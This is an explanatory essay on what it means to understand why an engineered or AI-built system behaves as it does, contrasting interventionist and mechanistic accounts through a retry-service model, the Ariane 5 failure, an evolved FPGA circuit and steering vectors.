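# Understanding why a system behaves as it does: counterfactual knowledge in engineering and in AI-built systems

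## What does it mean to understand why a system behaves as it does?

On most philosophical accounts, understanding why a system behaves as it does means grasping what its behaviour depends on. Some philosophers hold that this is the ability to say what would happen if somebody changed part of the system. Others hold that it requires a description of the system's internal parts and how they work together. The disagreement matters in practice because engineers constantly repair and alter things that someone else built. Since about 2025, AI has produced a growing share of new software and of the research behind new AI models, so the people who have to alter a program are often dealing with something that no person wrote.

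### Knowing that, knowing how and understanding why

An engineered system is anything that people or machines make to do a job, whether a device, a program or an AI model. A bedside alarm clock is a simple example. Its owner knows that it rang at seven on Monday and stayed silent on Tuesday. She also knows how to set the hour and arm the alarm. She may still not know why it stayed silent on Tuesday.

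Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, use the term "understanding-why" for understanding why something is the case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes a student who memorises many facts from a textbook and so knows a good deal, but seems to understand very little. Most philosophers also hold that understanding-why requires truth. If a man believes that an arsonist burnt down his house, but the real cause was faulty wiring, he does not understand why it burnt down, even if his explanation is coherent. Likewise, an engineer with a coherent but false account of a fault does not understand why it occurred and will repair the wrong part.

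Understanding-why concerns one fact at a time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article distinguishes it from understanding a whole subject. The philosopher Stephen Grimm likens such a subject to a system or structure with parts that depend on one another. A clock's owner who finds that she left its switch off on Monday night understands why it was silent on Tuesday, but that alone does not mean she understands clocks.

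Skill in using a thing can be mistaken for understanding it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described how a person who recognises an unfamiliar object as an alarm clock can predict that pressing certain buttons will produce a loud noise some hours later. The person needs no physics to do this, only the assumption that the object has the usual design and works properly. Dennett called this way of predicting the design stance, and contrasted it with the physical stance, in which a person predicts from components and physical laws. The design assumption supports many correct predictions, but it fails when the clock breaks, and it is little help to someone who wants the clock to do something its designer didn't provide for.

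### Variables, interventions and mechanisms

A *variable* is any feature of a system that can take more than one value. The alarm clock's variables include the time set for the alarm, the position of the switch, the charge in the battery and whether the buzzer is sounding.

An *intervention* changes one variable from outside and affects other variables only through that one. Sliding the switch to "off" is an intervention on the switch. Knocking the clock to the floor is not, even if the fall moves the switch to "off", because the fall may also crack the buzzer. If the clock then stays silent, nobody can tell whether the switch or the crack silenced it.

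A *what-if question* is a question about how an outcome would differ if some variable had another value, such as whether an alarm clock would have rung at seven if its switch had been off. An outcome has a *counterfactual dependence* on a variable if intervening on the variable would change the outcome ("counterfactual" is the philosophers' word for what would have happened in other circumstances). The ringing depends in this way on the switch and the battery, but not on the colour of the case or the bell symbol that many clocks light up when the alarm is on. Because the symbol and the ringing go together every morning, someone who sees the symbol at night can safely predict the alarm, but they could not silence it by cutting the wire that feeds the symbol. *Counterfactual knowledge* is the capacity to answer what-if questions about a system correctly.

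A *mechanism description* sets out the parts of a system, what each part does, and how their arrangement produces the outcome. In a quartz alarm clock, a crystal vibrates at a steady rate and a circuit keeps time by counting the vibrations. When the time matches the alarm setting, the circuit connects the battery to the buzzer.

A person can have counterfactual knowledge of a system without being able to describe its mechanism, and the reverse is also possible, at least to some degree. The owner of a digital watch who has tried every button can answer many what-if questions without ever having opened the case. An apprentice may have memorised the circuit diagram but be unable to say what would happen if the quartz crystal ran slow. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, call what the apprentice has "inert knowledge", meaning propositions that a person knows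 without seeing what follows from them in reasoning or in practice. Many philosophers require that a person "grasp" an explanation, and not merely know it, so that inert knowledge doesn't count as understanding. Despite such differences, Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld find that virtually all current accounts take understanding to consist at least partly in representing the right relations of dependence.

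People also explain a clock by its purpose, saying that it rings to wake its owner. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld call this functional understanding. It can apply across very different mechanisms, they note, since a clockwork alarm and a telephone both ring for the same reason. They argue that it also rests on causes. In a 2006 experiment, Lombrozo and the psychologist Susan Carey gave adults short stories followed by why-questions and candidate answers. Roughly, participants accepted an explanation of a feature by its function only if they also agreed that the thing would probably have lacked the feature if the feature had not served that function. So an explanation by purpose also involves a what-if claim, but about how the clock came to have a buzzer rather than what will happen to the buzzer if somebody rewires it.

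On the *interventionist account*, whose best-known version is by the philosopher James Woodward, explaining an outcome means showing what it counterfactually depends on. On the *mechanistic account*, it means describing the parts, activities and organisation that produce the outcome.

### AI-built systems

An AI-built system is an engineered system made largely by AI. Most of the relevant ones here are trained models or programs written by coding agents.

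A coding agent is an AI program that takes an instruction in ordinary language, writes and edits code, runs it and corrects it. Suppose a company asks such an agent for a small server program, which we'll call the retry service, to pass customers' requests on to a database. Connections sometimes fail, so the agent has the program resend a failed request up to three times. The operators know that the service runs well on most days, and they know how to change the retry limit in its settings file. One afternoon the database slows down, and the load on it climbs when they expected it to ease. A what-if question about that afternoon is whether the load would have climbed if the limit had been zero, so that a request that kept failing was sent once instead of four times. A mechanism description would describe the loop that resends requests, the timer that determines when a request counts as failed,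 and the queue that builds up at the database.

A trained model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are set by training on data. Nobody writes its behaviour by hand. Even when people designed every step of the training, an engineer could know each line of the training program and still be unable to find in it the reason for a particular answer. A trained model is AI-built when an AI has designed or run the training, for instance by generating the data, writing the training code or choosing which trial runs to make. The engineer then starts with less knowledge, because they did not make the decisions that shaped the training.

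Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes one such project. Researchers at Anthropic gave a group of the company's Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, and the computing cost about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

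### How much of the work AI now does

In the same publication, Anthropic put Claude's share of the code merged into the shared codebase its products run on at more than 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company's filing for its stock-market listing says Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026.

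The rise from 80% to 90% may partly reflect a change in what was measured. The May figure counts lines that reached production. Anthropic's filing did not define a "contribution" or disclose how much of the code goes live without human edits, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out. A similar dispute arose in 2025, when articles credited AI with 90% of Anthropic's code and Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* challenged the claim. Anthropic has since explained that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code.

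By Anthropic's count, the typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the filing, the average daily volume per engineer for the three months to the end of September is more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. But the quantity still indicates how much code each engineer now has to answer for, mostly by directing and reviewing the work.

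Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on 22 April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) adds that nobody has measured the industry-wide share. The closest available figures come from surveys by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools. Respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they committed in 2025. In a later edition, covered in NewsBreak's *AI-Generated Code Outpaces Developers’ Ability to Verify It, Sonar Report Finds*, the average was 65%. Both figures are respondents' guesses about their own work, and "significantly assisted" is a broad category.

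The main figure for research again comes from Anthropic, which in September 2026 published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a set of indicators for outsiders to follow. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is based on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where the AI at least does large pieces under close direction. None of the work measured had reached AL5. Anthropic derived the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*,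 and it concedes that there is no standard method and that using AI to grade AI's work has its own risks.

Nearly all of these numbers come from companies that sell the tools. On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a partial outside check based on eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. Staff told METR that research still advances mainly with AI as an assistant rather than through fully autonomous work. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*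 (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the deletions make METR's work harder to check. The exact percentages are less trustworthy than the direction of the trend, which is hard to doubt.

Reviewers' understanding does not seem to have kept up with AI-written code. In a 2026 LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and team leads in the United States and Europe, reported by Inc. Russia, only 26% were confident that they understood AI-written code as well as human-written code. While 82% said that staff still checked most or all AI-written code by hand, 58% said that the understanding extended only to the program's general intent. At Anthropic, one employee described good days with Claude and others "where everything breaks and I don't understand why". Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company has told investors it does not expect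 to be able to let Claude safely build successive generations of frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

It is less clear what that understanding would have to contain, and an incident Anthropic describes illustrates the difficulty. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time, traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging flag, reproduced the fault reliably and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days. In the terms above, Claude intervened on one variable after another until it found the one on which the crashes depended. In its account, Anthropic does not describe how the flag caused the crashes. The fix did not require that explanation, but it is a separate question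 whether the engineers could then safely make some other change to the same machines. Philosophical arguments and experiments on programmers are both relevant to that question. When people must change a system they did not build, do they need to know how it works inside, or what would happen if they changed it?

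## Which dependences explain a system's behaviour?

In the mid-twentieth century, the philosopher Carl Hempel proposed that explaining an outcome means deducing it from a law of nature and a statement of the circumstances. But some deductions of this kind explain nothing, and Woodward's *Explanation* discusses two well-known examples. Anyone can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, but the shadow is not why the pole is that tall. We can also deduce that Mr Jones, who regularly takes birth control pills, won't become pregnant, because men who regularly take them never do, but the pills are not the reason he won't.

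In Woodward's view, these deductions lack counterfactual dependence. A longer pole would cast a longer shadow, but lengthening the shadow by moving the light would not change the pole. Similarly, Mr Jones would still not become pregnant if he stopped taking the pills. *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward 1997) gives the electric field around a long charged wire as a case where the deduction does explain. The textbook derivation shows that the field is proportional to the charge density along the wire and inversely proportional to the distance from it. A physicist can use it to work out what the field would be with twice the charge or at twice the distance, and can apply the same method to a wire bent into a circle. She can also say what makes no difference, such as whether the wire is copper or iron, or who made it. Woodward holds that answering a range of what-if questions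 like these is necessary and sufficient for explanation.

### The retry service on an ordinary day

The retry service is simple enough to treat in the same way. Suppose that R requests arrive each second and that the server can handle 1,000 attempts a second. Each attempt fails with probability p = 0.01, independently of the others, and the service repeats a failed attempt up to r times. Every request gets a first attempt, a fraction p of requests need a second, a fraction p² need a third, and so on:

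attempts per second = R(1 + p + p² + … + p^r)

A user sees a failure only when the first attempt and all r repeats fail:

probability of a visible failure = p^(r+1)

With 800 requests a second, the formulas give these values:

| Retry limit r | Attempts per second | Requests that visibly fail | Average time between visible failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 1 in 100 | an eighth of a second |
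| 1 | 808 | 1 in 10,000 | 12.5 seconds |
| 2 | 808.08 | 1 in 1 million | 21 minutes |
| 3 | 808.08 | 1 in 100 million | 35 hours |

Three retries eliminate nearly all visible failures and add about eight attempts a second, nearly all of them from the first retry.

Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, quotes the definition of an explanation from Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. An explanation must include a generalisation that is at least approximately true and the actual values of the variables. The generalisation must yield the actual outcome, and must correctly yield a different one under at least one intervention. "One in 100 million with a limit of three, one in 100 with a limit of zero" therefore meets the minimum for explaining why users hardly ever see an error. The formula explains more, because it covers every limit and other failure rates. It holds only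 while the server has spare capacity, since p may rise once attempts approach 1,000 a second. It has no variable for who wrote the loop, so if a coding agent and a person write loops that behave identically, the failure rate is the same, just as the field around the wire is the same whoever runs the experiment.

### What makes a change an intervention

A falling barometer predicts a storm, much as the bell symbol on a clock predicts the alarm, but it does not explain the storm. Low atmospheric pressure causes both the falling reading and the storm, so in one sense it's true that if the barometer were falling, a storm would be coming. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, imagines an experimenter who uses a random number generator to choose a high or low reading and nails the dial in place. Storms then occur regardless of the reading. Woodward calls a counterfactual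 "active" when an intervention makes its if-clause true, and only active counterfactuals count towards an explanation.

The 2003 book, as Gijsbers quotes it, sets four conditions on a variable I that someone uses to change X to test whether X affects Y. In the retry service, I might be an engineer's edit to the settings file, X the retry limit and Y the rate of visible failures.

1. I causes X. The edit fails this condition if the service reads the file only when it starts and nobody restarts it.
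2. At some of its values, I overrides all the other causes of X, so that X depends on I alone. The edit fails if the program goes on adjusting the limit by itself according to how busy the database is.
3. I reaches Y only through X. The edit fails if it forces a restart that also clears out broken connections, because that alone would reduce failures.
4. I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts by a route other than through X. The edit fails if the engineer raises the limit only at night, when the network is quiet and fewer attempts fail anyway.

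An intervention on X with respect to Y then occurs when the variable I takes a value that actually causes the value of X. The last two conditions will be familiar to designers of drug trials. Patients who know they are getting the drug may recover because they feel hopeful, and a treatment group that was healthier from the start may recover even if the drug has no effect.

The conditions don't require a person to make the change, so a disk error that set the retry limit to zero and did nothing else would qualify. The change also doesn't have to be one that anyone could carry out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses the claim that the moon's gravity causes the tides. Any physical process that moved the moon might also disturb the tides directly, but Newtonian theory still determines what the tides would do if only the moon's pull were different.

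In practice, requiring the intervention I to override every other cause of X is often too strict. The encyclopedia article describes work by Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines on "soft" interventions, which add a source of variation to X and leave its existing causes in place. One example is giving randomly chosen people extra income on top of their wages.

### Why the logs mislead

Suppose an operator goes through 1,000 hours of the retry service's logs. There were outages in 20 of those hours, and in all 20 the service made more than 100,000 retries, against about 29,000 in a normal hour. It passed 100,000 in only five other hours. So 80% of the hours with that many retries contained an outage, compared with 2% of all hours. The operator proposes to prevent outages by lowering the retry limit.

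But outages make connections fail, and failed connections trigger retries. Outages and retries would therefore appear together in the logs even if retries had no effect on outages, and could do so even if retries made outages rarer. To test whether retries cause outages, the operator could copy the experiment with the nailed barometer. A random number generator picks some hours in advance, and in those hours the service repeats enough successful requests, such as harmless lookups, to push the retry count past 100,000 regardless of the network's condition. That adds about 28 attempts a second, which leaves the server well below capacity. If retries do not cause outages at that load, the chosen hours will have outages 2% of the time, the same as other hours.

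The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference. P(outage | many retries) is the probability of an outage given that somebody has observed many retries, here 0.80. P(outage | do(many retries)) is the probability given that somebody has caused them, here 0.02 if the retries are harmless. A jump in retries is still a good outage alarm, but the operator can't use the first probability to predict what lowering the limit would achieve.

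More logs of the same kind would not usually help. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that for almost all causal models of the sort Pearl uses, observational data do not determine what would happen under intervention. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) takes this result as its background. According to *From Dependence to Causation* (2016), the difference between what is observed and what would happen under intervention can be arbitrarily large, even when the intervention is tiny. With assumptions about which variables cause which, an analyst can sometimes use observational data to work out what an experiment would have found.

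### Structural equations and modularity

Modellers usually write such assumptions as structural equations. Each equation gives a variable's value in terms of its direct causes, and the modeller claims that the equation would still hold if someone intervened to set those causes.

A simplified retry service shows what this claim adds to an ordinary equation. Set the retry limit to one, and let F be the number of first attempts that fail in a given minute, S the number of resends and E the number of errors that users see. Every failure triggers one resend, and during this bad spell nine resends in ten succeed:

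S = F
E = F − 0.9S

In a minute with 100 failures there are 100 resends and 10 errors. Somebody who substitutes the upper equation into the lower gets a shorter model:

S = F
E = 0.1F

The two models fit every line of the logs equally well, but they give different predictions for what happens if an engineer switches retries off. Pearl represents an intervention by replacing the variable's equation with the chosen value and leaving the other equations unchanged, so S = F becomes S = 0. With 100 failures, the full model then gives 100 errors, while the shortened model still gives 10 because E does not depend on S in that model. The full model is right, so an engineer who relied on the shortened one would underestimate the errors tenfold. From the logs alone, an engineer might even conclude that resends do harm, because minutes with more resends also have more errors.

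Deleting one equation and keeping the rest makes sense only if the system is *modular*, meaning that somebody could change each relationship in it without disturbing the others. Woodward uses modularity to choose between models that fit the same data. Suppose the engineer has the service resend only half of the failed requests, so that S = 0.5F. In the full model, the other equation still holds and gives errors of 0.55F. In the shortened model, the 0.1 would have to become 0.55, even though nobody had touched the part of the system it was supposed to describe. The 0.1 combines two separate facts, how often the service resends and how often a resend works. Woodward writes that when a model keeps such facts apart, the system it represents behaves "like a machine, with independently changeable parts".

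The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in 2001 that modularity generally fails, and Woodward doesn't claim that every causal system has it. It fails in software, for example, when one timer determines both when an attempt counts as failed and when the resend goes out. Shortening the timer to speed up resends also turns some slow successes into failures. That one edit changes two relationships, so an engineer whose model treats them as separate will get the wrong answer.

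Structural equations can also answer questions about a particular past occasion. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) sets out Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. The what-if question "Will switching retries off increase errors?" belongs to doing. Another what-if question, "How many errors would there have been in that minute last Tuesday if retries had been off?", belongs to imagining, because its answer depends on what actually happened. To answer the second question, the analyst first infers from the 100 resends in Tuesday's log that 100 first attempts had failed. She then replaces the equation for S with S = 0, and recalculates to get 100 errors instead of the 10 that users saw.

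### Is the account circular?

Woodward explains what it means for X to cause Y in terms of interventions on X. He then defines an intervention as something that causes X and has no separate causal route to Y. Several critics have objected that nobody could learn what a cause is from such a definition.

Woodward concedes that he has not reduced causation to anything else, and doubts that anyone can, but he denies that this makes his account viciously circular. To test whether the retry limit affects visible failures, the engineer needs to know that her edit changed the limit and did not also clear out broken connections. She doesn't need to know beforehand whether the limit affects failures, or there would be no point in experimenting.

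The philosopher Henk de Regt replied that this defends Woodward's account as a theory of how people test causal claims, but not as a theory of what those claims mean. Clark Glymour accepted that the definition is not circular but called it ill-founded, because nobody could use it to identify any cause without already knowing others. Gijsbers tries to solve this problem by suggesting that people first learn about causes through their own actions, and that Woodward's conditions then extend the notion to cases where nobody acts.

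The interventionist account has content whichever side is right about meaning, because it conflicts with rival accounts. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, the interventionist counts the failure as a cause, since watering would have saved the plant. Theories that require a continuous physical process carrying energy or momentum from cause to effect don't count it as one. A programmer who has traced a crash to a check that somebody forgot to write will probably agree with the interventionist.

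The objection is not a serious problem for anyone modifying a system, because an engineer never starts from complete causal ignorance. But it does mean that every test of one dependence relies on assumptions about others. If the engineer is wrong about what a restart does, her experiment on the retry limit can mislead her just as the logs did.

### Explanations that cite no cause

Suppose an operator wants to share 800 requests equally among three servers but can't, because 800 is not divisible by three. That arithmetical fact seems to explain the failure completely, but it is not a cause, and nobody could intervene to make 800 divisible by three. Gijsbers gives other examples, such as how Newton's laws explain Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Laws are not events, so one law can hardly cause another.

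Even the retry service is partly a case of this kind. An intervention can change r, and perhaps p. But no intervention could change the fact that four independent attempts, each with a one-in-100 chance of failing, all fail once in 100 million times, because that is a theorem of probability.

In 1997 Woodward assumed that all explanation is causal in a suitably broad sense, but by 2000 he was offering an account of causal explanation only, which leaves room for other kinds. Saatsi and Pexton (2013), in *Reassessing Woodward's account of explanation*, argued that an explanation of Kleiber's law, the regularity by which animals' metabolic rates rise more slowly than their body mass, can show what the regularity depends on without citing causes. They concluded that explanations of regularities like this one need to meet only the counterfactual part of Woodward's account. Woodward (2018), in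 *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation*, explored a similar change, in which an explanation must still answer what-if questions but not every answer has to concern an intervention. The explanation in the operator's case meets this weaker requirement, because it tells us that the equal split would have worked with 801 requests.

Requiring explanations to rest on interventions rules out explaining a storm by a barometer reading. Anyone who drops this requirement for all explanations needs another way to exclude such cases. An engineer has less reason to drop it, because she wants to know what will happen when she changes something, and that is a question about an intervention even when part of the answer is arithmetic.

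## How far does a known dependence hold?

With three retries, the retry service's users saw an error in one request in 100 million, as long as the server had spare capacity. Once demand exceeds capacity, the same setting prevents no errors and doubles the load. Every dependence has a *range of validity*, the set of values and conditions within which it holds. An engineer who knows the dependence but not its range may repeat a change that worked last time and bring the system down.

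### The retry service above capacity

The server can handle 1,000 attempts a second, of which 1% fail anyway, so at most 990 can succeed. Suppose that demand rises to R = 1,100 requests a second and that the server rejects whatever it can't handle. The probability p that an attempt fails is then no longer fixed at 0.01. If A attempts arrive each second and 990 succeed,

p = 1 − 990/A

With no retries, A is 1,100, p is 0.10, and one request in ten fails. With retries, A also depends on p, because a failed attempt can trigger another. To solve for both, note that a request succeeds unless all r + 1 attempts fail, so the service completes R(1 − p^(r+1)) requests a second. That number must equal the 990 successful attempts, which gives

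p^(r+1) = 1 − 990/R = 0.10

The left-hand side is the share of requests that visibly fail, and r does not appear in 1 − 990/R. So 10% of requests fail whatever the retry limit, and the limit affects only the load:

| Retry limit r | Attempts that fail | Attempts per second | Requests that visibly fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1,100 | 10% |
| 1 | 32% | 1,448 | 10% |
| 2 | 46% | 1,848 | 10% |
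| 3 | 56% | 2,262 | 10% |

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the server does no work to reject an attempt. If rejecting attempts does take work, fewer than 990 attempts succeed and retries increase the number of errors.

We can use the same algebra to answer the question about the afternoon when the database slowed down. Suppose that demand stayed at 800 requests a second but only 720 attempts a second could succeed. Again, 10% of requests fail. The load is about 1,645 attempts a second with a retry limit of three and 800 with a limit of zero, so the load would not have climbed without retries.

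### Invariance and explanatory depth

The ordinary-day formula contains the number of requests but not the server's capacity, which is a background condition. A dependence may fail because one of its variables takes an extreme value, for example when the number of requests reaches 1,100. It may also fail because a background condition changes, for example when the database slows down.

Woodward calls a generalisation invariant only if it still holds under at least some interventions on the variables it contains. Stability under background changes is not enough, since any true generalisation is stable under some of them. For example, "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" stays true when the weather changes. But putting a penny in the pocket does not turn the penny into a dime, so the generalisation cannot explain why any particular coin there is a dime.

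Above this minimum, invariance comes in degrees. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use it to define explanatory depth: a generalisation explains more deeply the wider the range of interventions under which it holds. One of their shallow examples is an equation that predicts a plant's height from the water and fertiliser it receives:

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + error

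A gardener can use the equation to estimate what a little more water would do. The equation fails if she applies most of the season's water on the last day, because it includes only the season's total. An equation with a separate variable for each week's water would hold under more interventions, and a theory of how plants grow would presumably hold under more still.

Hitchcock and Woodward list seven ways one generalisation can be more invariant than another. They suggest that perhaps the most fundamental is to turn a background condition into a variable. By Galileo's law, an object falls 4.9t² metres in t seconds. This works for ordinary heights on Earth, but not for a drop from thousands of kilometres up, or on Mars. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius, so they cover those cases and also explain why Galileo's law holds near the ground on Earth. Adding capacity to the retry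 formula is a modest step of the same kind.

Applying to more things does not make a generalisation deeper in this sense. Hitchcock and Woodward imagine one neural circuit found in animals from snails to humans, and another found in a single species of snail. The generalisations about the common circuit describe far more animals, but both sets may hold under exactly the same interventions. The ordinary-day retry formula may describe a million servers correctly and still fail on every one of them above capacity. A deeper generalisation is also not always more accurate. A simple equation fitted to one field may predict plant growth there next summer better than a general theory of growth.

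Two ranges are easy to compare when one contains the other, as with Newton and Galileo, and harder to compare otherwise. *Invariance and Explanatory Depth*, an abstract for a 2012 philosophy conference, argues that no way of comparing them works in general. Counting interventions fails because there are always infinitely many. If a car's gear depends on the stick's position when the driver moves her hand in one way, it also does when she moves it in infinitely many slightly different ways. The abstract also rejects ranking interventions by importance or variety. In its example, two generalisations explain why water in a freezer is frozen. One seems deeper because the cause it cites fits the effect better, yet the other answers questions that are at least as important and more varied.

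These objections count against using depth to rank all explanations, but an engineer rarely needs such a ranking. She needs to know whether the dependence she is relying on will still hold under a particular change, such as 300 more requests a second.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after its main engine ignited, then broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the loss to software that had worked on the earlier Ariane 4.

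The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement and sends the results to the main computer. Before launch, one routine aligned the system by finding which way was down and which was north. Its results are meaningless once the rocket has left the ground. But on Ariane 4 it ran for 50 seconds after the system entered flight mode, so that the launch team could resume an interrupted countdown without spending 45 minutes or more on realignment. The feature proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it. The project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software, and the Board presumed this was because people were reluctant to change something that worked.

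While it ran, the routine calculated a quantity called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It then converted the result from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. A larger value causes an error. The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. On Ariane 4, the horizontal bias stayed within the limit. Ariane 5 followed a different path and built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

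When the value passed the limit, the computer in the backup unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The active unit, which ran identical software, failed about a twentieth of a second later. It then sent diagnostic data that the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply into the airflow that it broke up.

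At any given horizontal bias, the code did on Ariane 5 what it would have done on Ariane 4. The trajectory had changed, but the engineers had treated it as a background condition. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. Similarly, the backup unit gave good protection against random hardware faults, which seldom affect both units at once, but none against a design error that both shared.

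The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals for the expected flight would have exposed the fault, and a simulation after the accident reproduced it. In 1992, however, the project team had decided to leave the real units out of its simulations of complete flights, partly because the units would already have passed their own tests. The Board recommended that engineers identify every assumption the code makes about the values it receives, check the range each variable can take, and state any restrictions on a unit's use.

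### A circuit that no person designed

The Ariane engineers knew which variable could overflow but misjudged the values it would take. In a system that no person designed, engineers may not know which variables matter. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that a computer produced by artificial evolution on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can reset.

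The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. It could use 100 cells but no clock and no external components. Many people thought this impossible, because each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, far too fast to time a tone in any obvious way. The program started with 50 random configurations. It loaded each one onto the chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone and scored the output. It then bred the next 50 mainly from the better performers, with random mutations. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit seemed to work perfectly.

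Thompson wanted to know which cells the circuit was using. Only about half of them had a wired path to the output. He had a program hold randomly chosen cells at a constant value, one after another, and leave each one fixed if performance did not suffer. With some adjustments by hand, this left 32 cells that the circuit needed, including some with no path to the output. Holding one of these constant severely degraded the circuit, even though no other cell used its result. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The wiring diagram did not show this dependence, and he found it only by holding the cells constant.

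The circuit also depended on temperature and on its position on the chip. During evolution, the chip had stayed within about five degrees of 31.2°C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. The output for the higher tone became unsteady when Thompson heated the chip to 43.0°C with a light bulb, as did the output for the lower tone when he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. Moving the circuit to another part of the same chip reduced its score by about 7%, but another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance there.

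Human designers usually avoid such surprises by building circuits from modular parts that interact only in restricted ways. The evolutionary program had no such restriction and kept whichever circuits scored well. It tested them all on the same corner of a single chip in one laboratory.

Later work on a modern chip found similar sensitivity. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) first loaded a simple hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of the same model, and it ran on all of them at frequencies within about 6% of one another. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and copied it to the other three. It produced no measurable output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero. They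 tested only one evolved oscillator this way, but the result fits Thompson's.

### Finding the limit in advance

Watching a system work normally may give no warning that a limit is near. With three retries, the retry service makes 990 attempts a second when it receives 980 requests, and 1,000 attempts when it receives 990. An operator who plots these points will see a straight line. At 995 requests, the model gives about 1,349 attempts, and visible failures jump from one in 100 million to one in 200.

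An engineer whose model includes capacity can calculate where this will happen. Without such a model, an engineer has to test under more varied conditions than the system has met so far. Thompson proposed evolving each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages. He did not claim that this was certain to work, because nobody can test every combination of conditions. The method also covers only the conditions somebody thinks to vary, so testing ten chips at ten temperatures would not reveal a sensitivity to nearby radio signals, for example.

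Researchers face the same problem when they control trained models with *steering vectors*. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. To make a steering vector, researchers take the difference between the activations for examples that show some behaviour, such as flattery, and those for examples that do not. Adding the vector to the activations while the model runs should make the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it should make it less likely. Tests on sample prompts show how the vector changes the model's responses to those prompts, but the developer also needs to know whether it will have the same effect on prompts that nobody has tried.

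A steering vector's effect can be uneven even on familiar kinds of prompt. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared vectors built from seven types of prompt in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. All seven worked on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of the one intended. A developer who sees only the average could therefore expect a vector to work on inputs where it has the opposite effect.

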